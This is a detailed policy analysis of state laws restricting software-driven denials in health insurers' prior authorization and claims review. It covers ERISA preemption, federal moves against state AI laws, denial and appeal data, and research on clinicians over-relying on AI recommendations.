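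For the industry as a whole, "never" is hard to defend, because four of the insurers that NAIC surveyed had a denial tool running in the individual market. The League's statement could still be true in Maryland, since those tools may only flag requests for a person to deny, and the four companies may not sell there.

AHIP worded the assurance more carefully in its 2025 letter, limiting it to prior authorization, final determinations and clinical reasons. The assurance doesn't cover administrative denials, recommendations to a reviewer, or anything that happens after treatment. In the NAIC survey, 24 of the 76 individual-market insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for retrospective review, and 18 for downcoding. An insurer could keep its promises about prior authorization and still use AI to reduce payments after treatment.

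### The 2025 pledge on prior authorization

In June 2025, dozens of insurers signed a voluntary pledge, which they announced with the federal health department. Signatories now cover 270 million people, according to AJMC (2026), a trade journal. The six commitments, which AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026) sets out, are to:

- require fewer authorizations;
- honor a previous insurer's approval for 90 days when a patient changes plans in the middle of treatment;
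- explain denials clearly;
- adopt common electronic submissions;
- answer more requests in real time;
- have a clinician review clinical denials.

AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) showed state regulators slides in June 2026 in which the heading for the last commitment includes the words "AI Limited to Approvals", but the commitment itself does not mention AI. It provides that a "licensed and qualified clinician" will review every prior authorization denial based on medical necessity, and adds that this "reflects existing practices". *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, a critique by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, objects that a promise to continue an existing practice changes little.

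The pledge is weaker than the state laws but covers more plans. It requires a clinician to review a denial, whereas California requires a clinician to make the decision after considering the patient's circumstances. It applies to "all coverage types", including the self-insured plans that most state insurance laws do not reach. No regulator is responsible for enforcing the pledge.

The main reported result is that insurers had eliminated 11% of prior authorizations, or 6.5 million, according to the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior Authorization, Support Continuity of Care* (2026). In Medicare Advantage, the cut was more than 15%. But in a fact sheet, AHIP (2026) wrote that the 11% reduction "will result" during 2026, which makes it a projection. The pledge also counts changes since January 2024, so some of the reduction may come from decisions insurers made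 well before they signed.

The base for the percentage is also unclear. If a reduction of 6.5 million was 11%, insurers started with about 59 million requests. KFF counted 53 million in Medicare Advantage alone in 2024, and 15% of those would be about eight million, more than the reported reduction. AHIP's survey, which left out prescription drugs, must therefore have counted only some plans or some requests.

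AHIP did not tell reporters which services insurers had dropped or how the cuts differed among companies, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026). Federal officials had spoken of public dashboards, but a year later none existed. Eight signatories of the pledge had not signed an April 2026 update on the technology for electronic requests. After reporters asked, one of them, EmblemHealth, said it would sign. Representative Greg Murphy, a physician who had appeared at the launch, said the pledge had "no teeth".

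Aetna's president, Steve Nelson, said there was "no question that we need to make more progress", according to Axios' *Prior authorizations fell after insurer pledges* (2026).

The commitment most likely to expand automation takes effect in 2027, when insurers are to issue at least 80% of approvals in real time. BCBSA's chief executive instead described the target as 80% of electronic requests. If an insurer gets 1,000 electronic requests and approves 900, the written commitment requires 720 instant approvals, while the chief executive's version requires 800 instant answers, whether approvals or denials. The written version is safer for patients because quick denials don't count toward the target.

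### Optum's new tools

Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, announced two AI products for prior authorization on February 4, 2026. Digital Auth Complete helps doctors' offices assemble and submit requests. InterQual Auth Accelerator helps insurers review them by turning the doctor's records into a searchable form and comparing them with clinical criteria. The insurer can choose anything from AI-guided review to fully automated approval, and Optum (2026) says that the product "does not auto-deny cases".

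Optum presented the launch as a way to speed approvals. In recent use, requests prepared with the provider tool won approval on the first attempt 96% of the time. By comparison, Medicare Advantage insurers approved about 92% of all requests in 2024. Optum gave no rate for similar requests prepared without the tool.

Early results from the insurer's tool showed a 56% cut in review time, but Optum did not report approvals and denials separately. If the saving came from routine approvals, physicians may be spending as long as before on difficult cases. If it also came from denials, reviewers are spending less time on the cases in which a missed detail hurts the patient most. A state examiner could ask an insurer using the tool how much review time it saved on approvals and on denials.

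In explaining the launch, Optum cites the insurers' pledge and a federal rule that sets deadlines of 72 hours for urgent requests and seven days for ordinary ones. It does not mention state AI laws. Optum began testing the tool for insurers with two large health plans in late 2025, according to Becker's *Optum rolls out AI-powered prior authorization tools for payers, providers* (2026). Bans on automated denials in several states may have made an approve-only product easier to sell, but insurers were already asking for that design.

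### What changed in the states with laws

Little public evidence shows insurers changing how they review requests because of a state AI law. The clearest local document is Molina Healthcare of California's *Senate Bill (SB) 1120 (Becker) Health Care Coverage* (2024), a notice to doctors in its network. It summarizes the act and links to the text but announces no change in Molina's own reviews. The changes that insurers have publicized are mostly national:

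| Change | Where | Stated reason | Tied to a state AI law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molina's notice to doctors | California | SB 1120 | Yes, but it announces no new practice |
| Plans' affirmations to the regulator | California | SB 1120 | Yes |
| Quarterly counts of denials using software | Maryland | HB 820 | Yes |
| 11% fewer prior authorizations | National | Voluntary pledge | No |
| Humana's plan to drop about a third of its authorization requirements | National | Simpler, faster care | No |
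| Optum's AI products | National | Federal deadlines and the pledge | No |

Humana announced in July 2025 that it would eliminate a third of its prior authorization requirements by January 1, 2026 (Fortune, 2025). This may not reduce authorization requests by a third, because some services generate far more requests than others.

No insurer is publicly known to have withdrawn a tool or hired reviewers in response to these laws, though insurers could have hired physicians or hidden recommended denials from reviewers without announcing it. No insurer has published its compliance costs either. AHIP gave no estimate when it used the phrase "cost prohibitive", and the Texas association wants legislators to estimate the cost of each new AI mandate in advance.

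Vendor contracts are the best evidence that the main rule codified existing practice. Several insurers told the NAIC that their vendors were allowed to automate approvals but not denials. Their answers were due in January 2025, the month California's act took effect and before Texas, Arizona, Nebraska or Maryland had passed theirs. The insurers had therefore adopted the restriction on paper before most of the laws required it, though they were describing their own arrangements and nobody has published an audit of them.

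The same survey shows that other duties were new for some companies. Humphreys reports that 59 of 84 insurers audited their AI models and 25 did not. Asked what they documented, 69 listed the accuracy of a model's results, but only 53 listed unfair discrimination. The answers cover all of an insurer's AI, so they do not show how many review tools went unchecked. An insurer that had never audited its models would have substantial new work under Maryland's quarterly reviews, even if a physician had always signed its denials. The states have not published a second survey that would show whether the 25 have started auditing.

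## Where state law stops: employer plans, federal programs and preemption

An insurer can set its software to approve requests but never deny them, and state law requires this for only some of its members. Suppose two Californians, Ana and Ben, carry cards from the same insurer. Ana's employer bought a policy, so the insurer pays her claims from its own money. Ben's employer hires the insurer to run its plan but pays its workers' claims itself. Ana and Ben each need a knee scan, the same tool recommends denial, and the same physician agrees after ten seconds. The Physicians Make Decisions Act protects Ana but not Ben, because his employer pays his claims.

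### How ERISA separates the two plans

The difference comes from three clauses of ERISA, which courts apply in order:

1. The preemption clause displaces state laws that "relate to" an employer's benefit plan. A rule on who may deny a claim plainly relates to one, so under this clause alone both Ana and Ben would lose California's protection.
2. The savings clause preserves state laws that regulate insurance. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *Kentucky Association of Health Plans v. Miller* (2003), the state must direct the law at insurers, and the law must substantially affect how insurers and their customers pool risk. Judge Drozd held in the Cigna case that the clause preserved California's physician rule, so Ana gets her protection back.
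3. The deemer clause bars states from deeming an employer's plan to be an insurer. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), the Court held that this puts self-insured plans beyond the reach of state insurance law, including laws that the savings clause preserves. Ben gets nothing back.

California might try to regulate Ben's insurer directly, since the insurer holds a state license and does the same work for both plans, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt in *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016). Vermont had required insurers and plan administrators to send claims data to a state database. The Court held that the state could not demand a self-insured plan's data, even from the outside company that ran the plan. Maryland's quarterly count of denials involving software would probably meet the same objection if the state extended it to self-insured plans.

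The insurer may still give Ben the same review as Ana, because running one process is easier than running two. Ben's employer could also require it in the contract. But if the insurer doesn't review Ben's request properly, California's regulator can't do much about it.

### How many people the laws can reach

National surveys of employers have put the share of covered workers in self-insured plans like Ben's between about 60% and 67% in recent years. A rough estimate can start by assuming that 155 million people have employer coverage, 65% of them in self-insured plans, and that another 20 million buy their own policies.

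| | Millions of people |
| --- | --- |
| Employer coverage, insured (35% of 155) | 54 |
| Individual policies | 20 |
| Within reach of state insurance law | 74 |
| All private coverage (155 + 20) | 175 |

By this estimate, state laws could cover 42% of privately insured people. The figure rises to 48% if the self-insured share is 60% and the individual market is 25 million people. So even if every state passed a law like California's, the laws would still leave out more than half of privately insured people.

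Thirteen states, including California and Texas, have laws in force or due to take effect by January 2027 that limit the use of software in medical-necessity denials. These states have a little over 40% of the US population. If their mix of plans matches the national one, their laws apply to about 18% of privately insured Americans (42% of 42%).

Maryland's regulator reported that 17.4% of people under 65 have state-regulated coverage, which allows a check on the method. If 700 of every 1,000 Marylanders under 65 have private coverage, state law reaches 174 of those 700, or 25%. That share would be 27% if 650 had private coverage and 23% if 750 did.

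That is well below the national estimate, likely in part because many Marylanders work for the federal government, whose employee health plans fall under a separate federal law that also displaces state rules on benefits. Other states will differ from the average for different reasons, so the 18% is only a rough guide.

### What protects people in self-insured plans

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review when a plan denies a claim. The Labor Department's rules require a different person to decide the appeal without deferring to the first decision, and to consult a health professional if the denial was based on medical judgment. The rules do not expressly require a clinician for the first denial, so Ben's plan could let software alone issue it unless the plan's terms promise that a physician will decide, as Cigna's did.

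Nobody has settled what a full and fair review means when a plan uses AI. According to KFF, the Labor Department has not addressed the question in guidance or regulations. Ben can also take a denial to external review, which the Affordable Care Act extended to everyone with private coverage. Both protections apply only if he appeals, and most patients don't appeal.

If Ben sues and wins, the court can order the plan to cover the scan and sometimes to pay his lawyer. It generally can't compensate him for harm caused by the delay. The classic example is *Corcoran v. United HealthCare* (1992). Florence Corcoran's doctor wanted her hospitalized for a high-risk pregnancy, but the company reviewing care for her employer's self-insured plan authorized ten hours a day of home nursing instead. The fetus died while no nurse was on duty. A federal appeals court held that ERISA preempted the family's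 state-law claim for wrongful death and did not itself provide damages.

The Supreme Court blocked similar state-law suits in *Aetna v. Davila* (2004), which also limits people in insured employer plans. Ana has a better chance than Ben of a proper first review, but if the insurer wrongly denies her care, she may not recover much more than he would. An insurer that loses such a case usually pays for the care it should have covered, plus legal fees.

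The Labor Department can enforce the rules without waiting for a patient to sue. In 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth company that administers self-insured plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied claims for urine drug tests in bulk without assessing medical necessity and denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes. KFF describes the alleged process as automated, without human review, though not necessarily AI. The department relied on ERISA's claims rules and fiduciary duty, as the Cigna plaintiffs did.

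The parties' settlement set up a fund to compensate members whose claims UMR had improperly denied. The case shows that a regulator can challenge bulk denials under a law that does not mention software, but the settlement does not bind other administrators.

### Oliva's proposal: regulate the software as a product

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, has proposed a way for states to help Ben as well as Ana. *Algorithms Deny Humans Health Care* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) reported Oliva's argument that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had authority over insurers' coverage algorithms. In a newer article, due in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2027, Oliva looks to the states instead, partly because, in Oliva's view, patients cannot wait for federal action.

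Monahan's *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026) proposes that each state pass an Algorithm Validation Act and create an office of data scientists, biostatisticians, health researchers and civil rights lawyers to run it. A vendor would have to validate a coverage algorithm before any plan could use it, much as makers of high-risk medical devices need FDA review before selling them. The state would keep monitoring the algorithm afterward. Vendors would also have to disclose enough information for patients to appeal, and patients could sue.

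All these duties fall on the vendor, not the plan. Oliva argues that this makes the act a law of general applicability, like the pharmacy rules and taxes that already affect self-insured plans, so ERISA should not preempt it. The vendor of the knee-scan tool would have to meet the same standard for Ana's request and Ben's.

Recent cases on pharmacy benefit managers give some idea of how a court might rule. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas law on what these companies must pay pharmacies, even when they work for self-insured plans. The law affected plans' costs but did not dictate their choices. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down parts of an Oklahoma law that regulated the pharmacy networks plans could offer, because those rules governed benefit design.

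Oliva's act would fall between the two. Requiring a vendor to measure and publish a tool's error rate looks more like Arkansas's law, since the plan can still decide claims as it likes. Requiring the tool to give weight to the treating doctor's recommendation would come closer to telling the plan how to decide. The disclosures for appeals resemble the reporting that the Court disallowed in Vermont, and a judge might see a patient's suit against a vendor over a denied scan as an ERISA claim in substance. A state that wanted to test the theory could start by requiring only the error rates.

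Monahan, who admires the proposal, notes that Oliva concedes the doctrine is unpredictable. Oliva argues that even if courts exclude self-insured plans, the act would still reach insured plans, Medicaid plans, Medicare Advantage, and the plans of churches and of state and local governments. But self-insured plans are the largest group that existing state laws miss, so excluding them would defeat much of the act's purpose. Medicare Advantage also has a broad preemption clause, and a judge who rejected the vendor argument under ERISA might well reject it there too.

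The act also leaves unclear how it would treat an insurer that builds its own tool or owns the company that does, as UnitedHealth owns naviHealth. If the insurer counts as a vendor, the law begins to look like regulation of plan administration, but if it doesn't, insurers have a reason to bring their tools in-house.

The proposal is still useful because it addresses accuracy, which a physician-review requirement does not. Oliva answers the objection that validation would stifle innovation by arguing that a law that keeps clinically unsound tools off the market has done its job. That is a good answer for unsound tools, but validation also costs money for sound ones. A state could exempt tools that only speed up approvals.

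### Medicaid

Medicaid managed care plans are private companies that states hire, so a state can set conditions in their contracts without a dispute over ERISA. Federal rules already require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services. The rules do not mention AI or automation, but a plan that let software deny care on its own would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

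KFF notes that states can also use their contracts to require plans to disclose their use of AI in prior authorization. CMS reviews these contracts. States could use these powers to address the denials Maryland's hospitals complained about, without passing a new insurance statute. MACPAC had issued draft recommendations on automation by May 2026.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

ERISA, which Congress passed in 1974, limits the state laws. Since 2025, the Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to add a federal limit aimed specifically at state AI rules. Congress has twice declined to enact one. The Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the 2025 budget bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), and a similar provision did not make it into that year's defense bill.

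President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. The order directs the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations. The order also told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

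An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress displaces them, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained. The order's practical effect therefore depends on lawsuits, funding conditions and the Commerce list. There is no reliable report that Commerce has published the list, and in late May K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) still called execution of the strategy "incomplete". The delay also holds up a federal reporting standard on AI models, because the order's timetable for that standard starts only when the list is published.

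On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt many state AI laws. States would keep their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers, but they could not regulate AI development or, according to a summary in the National Law Review, "unduly burden Americans' use of AI".

In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law would preempt some state AI rules, with Colorado's general AI law as its example. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority. The Justice Department had already sued over the Colorado law.

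The bills in Congress have become narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), these duties concern catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

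As of December 2026 none of this is law, and bills still pending when the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one.

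### Would a utilization-review law count as an AI law?

The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the executive order "squarely targets" state laws on automated decisions in health care, even though the order never mentions health. In support of this, ZwillGen expected the Commerce list to focus on bias testing, impact assessments and transparency, and the state laws have similar provisions. California's act bans discriminatory tools, Maryland's requires quarterly performance reviews, and Utah's requires public disclosure. The order also exempts child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI from its planned legislation, but not insurance.

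The opposing view is that these are insurance laws, even though they mention software. States have licensed utilization reviewers and reserved denials to physicians for decades. One of the order's main complaints about state laws is that they force models to change their output. A physician-review requirement doesn't do that. It only prevents the insurer from treating the output as the decision.

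The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves the regulation of insurance to the states. Under it, a federal statute does not override a state insurance law unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance, and the FTC Act applies to insurance only to the extent that state law does not regulate the business. That would make it hard for the FTC to use its general powers against California's act. The task force's commerce argument would also be difficult to sustain, because the Supreme Court has long accepted that Congress can let states regulate insurance even where this burdens interstate trade.

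The 1945 act may not protect state laws on utilization review. In *Union Labor Life v. Pireno* (1982), the Supreme Court held that an insurer's use of a peer review committee to judge whether chiropractors' treatment and fees were reasonable was not part of the "business of insurance". That case concerned the act's antitrust exemption, which the Court reads more narrowly than the act's protection for state statutes, so the state laws would probably still be protected. Congress could also remove the protection by passing a preemption law that specifically mentions insurance.

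| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Likely effect on a utilization-review law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14365 | In force, but cannot preempt by itself | Possible lawsuit or loss of funds |
| FTC statement | Proposed | Small, because of the 1945 act |
| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | Unclear, and greatest for duties that apply only to software |
| June draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Never enacted | Little, since insurers mostly use models that others develop |
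| FRONTIER Act | Pending, and due to lapse in January | Almost none, since it keeps state rules for companies that use AI |

The effect of the White House framework is the hardest to predict. KFF reads it as acknowledging that some state protections should survive, but says it is unclear whether consumer protections in this area would. Much would depend on how a state wrote its law. Arizona's requirement of "independent medical judgment" applies equally to a chatbot and a nurse's note, so it is easy to defend as a general rule. Maryland's count of denials applies only when software is involved, which makes it a more obvious target for preemption.

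Oliva's proposal puts the duties on vendors, which helps it avoid ERISA preemption. But a federal ban on state laws about AI *development* could preempt those duties while leaving in place the state laws that bind insurers. The FRONTIER Act focuses on catastrophic risk, so it would probably not preempt state rules for a knee-scan tool. The June draft might have preempted them if the tool was built on a trained model.

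Federal pressure can also influence state legislation without preempting it. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that states had shifted toward subjects the order promised to leave alone, such as child safety and data centers, and suggested that the order had contributed to the shift. The conservative states of Alabama, Georgia and Utah still passed laws on insurers' AI in the same months, despite the order.

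Enforcement may be more vulnerable. The order tells federal agencies to consider making grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce a conflicting AI law while it receives the money. A state that agreed could keep its utilization-review law, but insurers would have little reason to fear it because patients mostly can't enforce these laws themselves.

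## What has been measured: denials, appeals and the effect of human review

No study appears to have estimated how a state law on AI in utilization review has affected denials, delays or patients' health. A web search found none, but it did not cover research databases such as PubMed, so a recent paper may exist. The available evidence is indirect, and most of it predates the laws.

*Examining the Impact of Senate Bill 1160 on Utilization Review*, by the research organization RAND, evaluates an earlier California law that waived advance review of most treatment in the first 30 days after a work injury. The effects were small. The odds that an injured worker got a recommended brace or immobilizer rose by 8%, but the time to first treatment did not change significantly. RAND thinks the likely reason is that insurers were already approving common early treatments promptly. The AI laws may also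 have small effects, since most insurers say that physicians were already making their denials.

RAND also found a slight fall in MRI scans, which SB 1160 did not cover. Either the law changed doctors' habits outside its scope, or something else changed in the same period. It would be just as hard to tell these explanations apart in a study of an AI law.

### Denials in marketplace plans

The most detailed public figures on denials by private insurers come from plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own coverage. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that insurers received after treatment. Insurers denied 19% of in-network claims, or about 85 million, and denial rates ranged from 3% to 36% across insurers.

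In 2026 insurers also had to start publishing figures on prior authorization. Marketplace insurers denied 18% of standard requests in 2025 and Medicaid managed care plans denied 14%, according to MedCity News (2026). Denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% among insurers (Hughes, 2026, *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows*). The median response took about a day, so a law could do little to speed up the typical decision, though it could still speed up the slowest ones.

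These totals are too coarse to show the effect of an AI law. Medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons that marketplace insurers gave for in-network denials, while administrative reasons made up 25% and "other" made up 36%. If a law eliminated a fifth of the medical-necessity denials, which would be a large effect, total denials would fall by about 1% and the denial rate would go from 19% to 18.8%. This estimate is rough because one claim can be denied for several reasons. The prior authorization figures are percentages for all services combined, so they don't show which kinds of care insurers refused. Neither set of figures records whether software was used in the decisions.

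The available figures also predate most of the laws. HealthCare.gov serves Texas and Nebraska, whose laws began to apply in January 2026, but not California or Maryland, which run their own marketplaces. The first prior authorization figures that could reflect the Texas and Nebraska laws are due in March 2027.

Figures from a long-running series can still need correction. KFF had to revise Lo, Long and colleagues (2025), *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, 14 months after publishing it because CMS had corrected the federal data.

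### California's external reviews

External review is more informative about whether a denial was right, because an independent physician looks at the case. California has published every decision by its health plan regulator's reviewers since 2001 in *Independent Medical Review (IMR) Determinations, Trend*. In 2024, the last year before the Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect, members got the service they wanted in 73.1% of the cases that qualified for review, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care's *2024 Annual Report*. The table shows the outcomes of disputes over medical necessity, though the review rates also include other types of dispute.

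| Plan | Reviews per 10,000 members | Reviewer upheld the denial | Reviewer overturned it | Plan reversed itself first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Shield of California | 5.6 | 19% | 66% | 16% |
| Anthem Blue Cross | 4.4 | 24% | 58% | 18% |
| UnitedHealthcare of California | 2.6 | 9% | 21% | 70% |
| Kaiser | 0.4 | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| All full-service plans | 1.4 | 24% | 53% | 23% |

The figures for 2025, the act's first year, do not appear to be public, so California has a "before" but no "after".

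Other states overturn a large share of denials too. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) examined 51,236 external reviews in California, New York, Washington and Oregon from 2019 to 2023. Reviewers overturned 46% of the denials, according to Becker's *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. The rate depends heavily on the type of care, and was nearly one-third for genetic tests in cancer patients, according to UCSF's *Insurance Appeals*. New York's rate was 46.7% from May 2019 to December 2025, according to *Many denied health insurance claims are overturned*, a summary of a letter in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Pennsylvania, which began its own program in January 2024, overturned half of 517 denials in the first year.

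Like Maryland's reversal rates, these figures cover only the denials that patients contested, so they do not measure how often insurers are wrong.

### Why 2024 and 2025 are hard to compare

When California publishes its 2025 health plan figures, a change will not by itself show that the new act had an effect, because the rate at which reviewers overturned workers' compensation denials fell by about a fifth that year without it. California runs a separate external review system for injured workers, which the act did not change. Reviewers there overturned 12.7% of denials in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Shows California Workers' Comp Medical Review Denials Still Rarely Overturned* (2025), and 10.2% in 2025, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations (2026).

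The overturn rate also depends on the mix of cases. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) reports that more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, were overturned in California's state-regulated commercial plans. If 200 of 1,000 external reviews concern one such drug, and reviewers overturn 80% of those and 45% of the rest, the overall rate is 52%. If insurers then agree to cover the drug, those 200 cases disappear and the rate falls to 45%, even though reviewers treat the remaining cases the same way as before.

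A lower reversal rate could also mean either that insurers are issuing fewer bad denials or that patients have started to contest sound denials because they heard about the law or found a language model to write the appeal.

Several other things changed in California around the same time. Insurers made their national pledge on prior authorization in June 2025. After the state fined Cigna that year, the company agreed to re-review the claims it had denied through the faulty process, according to the California Department of Managed Health Care. A second organization began handling some of the state's external reviews on January 1, 2026, under the department's *APL 25-017* (2025), and its physicians may be stricter or more lenient than the first organization's.

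### What doctors report

In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 93% of doctors said that prior authorization delayed necessary care, and 29% said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as hospitalization, permanent injury or death (Chatlani 2025, *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*).

The association campaigns against prior authorization, and doctors are more likely to remember the requests that went badly. Even so, 29% is high enough to suggest that wrongful delays do real damage. The figure doesn't measure AI's share of that damage, because a doctor who gets a denial letter usually can't tell whether software took part. For the same reason, the 61% of doctors who said they were concerned about AI and denials isn't a measure of AI's role either.

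### How much review is enough?

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that most state laws require a human reviewer without specifying what the reviewer must do. He told KFF Health News that the laws don't make clear how much review is enough, and that people tend to get lazy over time and approve whatever the computer suggests. Mello's group at Stanford has the same worry.

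Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, gives three reasons why a human reviewer may agree with an AI tool's recommendation. First, the recommendation pulls the reviewer's own estimate toward it, even when the reviewer tries to discount it (anchoring). Second, agreeing is less work. A physician can accept a denial with one click, but overriding it means finding reasons, writing them down and taking responsibility for departing from the tool. Third, people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much (automation bias). Employers can make these problems worse with speed targets. Schwarcz concludes that the law should ask whether the reviewer "could realistically do anything other than agree".

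The objection applies more to Nebraska's sole-basis rule than to the Arizona and California laws, which at least set a standard for the review, though a vague one. But no state specifies how far a physician may rely on a recommendation after reading the file.

Schwarcz would fill the gap through the courts. In a bad-faith suit, a policyholder can recover more than the unpaid benefit if the insurer handled the claim unreasonably, though in most states the denial must also have been wrong. Schwarcz wants courts to give more weight to how the insurer handled the claim, partly because a patient whose claim nobody considered has suffered an indignity even if the denial was correct. Evidence that a tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors would not rebut this reason.

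But this remedy would reach fewer people than the statutes. ERISA generally blocks bad-faith suits over private employers' plans, including insured ones, so the remedy would mostly help people who buy their own policies.

### Experiments on people who check a machine

No published experiment seems to have tested insurers' own physicians. The closest evidence comes from studies of clinicians making diagnoses, and it supports Schwarcz's worry. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology*, had 27 radiologists score 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong.

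| Radiologists' experience | Scored correctly when the suggestion was right | Scored correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped a lot, which supports Maryland's rule that the reviewer be a specialist in the treatment. But even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

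Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians an explanation of the biased model's output did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy. An insurer that tries to satisfy the law by printing a tool's reasons beside its recommendation may therefore not protect reviewers from the tool's errors.

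Training may not be enough to protect physicians from bad AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Those who got sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnostic cases, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3%.

Human reviewers sometimes catch a tool's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline used a tool that displayed a risk score for each call, and a software fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had their own information from the call and from county records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A physician who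 sees only an AI-written summary has no separate information to check it against.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. Utilization review probably includes both kinds of task. Software may well be better at finding a lab value in 300 pages of records, and a physician better at seeing that an unusual patient doesn't fit the criteria.

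There is also some evidence on how the timing of an AI's recommendation affects reviewers. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays, and had some record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Hiding the recommendation at first would make physicians more independent, but some would then stick to their own mistakes.

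Insurers save money when their reviewers agree with the tool. No one in these experiments had an employer with that incentive, so the experiments may understate the problem.

### Logs, agreement rates and planted errors

A state could answer part of Schwarcz's objection by requiring a minimum record for each denial. The record would list which documents the physician opened and when, the criterion the patient failed to meet, the passage in the chart that shows it, and whether a tool had recommended denial. The log of opened documents would be the most valuable part, because software can write a plausible reason after the fact, but the insurer would have to falsify the log to show that a physician opened a file when none had.

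Time logs would catch extreme cases such as Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds per review. Requiring a minimum review time is a worse idea, because a physician can leave a file open while doing something else, and some denials are obvious. It would also be expensive. Spending five minutes on each of Cigna's 300,000 denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. An insurer facing that cost might decide to cover the vitamin D tests instead, but its customers would pay for them through their premiums.

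Agreement rates become useful once someone has measured the tool's errors. If a physician agrees with 99% of a tool's recommendations, and an independent check finds that 10% of the tool's recommendations are wrong, the physician caught at most one error in ten.

Airport security has a more direct test. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-ray scans of ordinary bags, and supervisors count how many the screeners spot. An insurer could plant test files with wrong recommendations in its physicians' queues and report the share the physicians caught. A state could set a minimum for that share. None of the state laws described so far appears to require such tests.

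SB 363, a 2025 California bill, would fine an insurer if more than half of its external reviews in any one category of care ended in a reversal (California Legislature, 2025). Reversals by the insurer itself would count, so it could not avoid the fine by reversing a denial at the last minute. In 2024, the reversal rates for all medical-necessity reviews combined were above half for Blue Shield (82%) and Anthem (76%) and just below half for Kaiser (47%). But the fine would depend on appeals, which very few patients file.

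### What a regulator sees out of 10,000 denials

In KFF's marketplace data for 2024, patients appealed at least 262,982 of 85 million in-network denials to the insurer and took at least 5,881 to external review. Insurers upheld the denial in 66% of appeals and overturned it in about 34%. KFF could not calculate how often external reviewers overturned denials, so the last line of this table uses the 46% from the four-state study. The 10% rate of wrongful denials is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

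| | Out of 10,000 denied claims |
| --- | --- |
| Wrongful denials (assumed) | 1,000 |
| Appeals to the insurer | 31 |
| Denials the insurer overturns | 11 |
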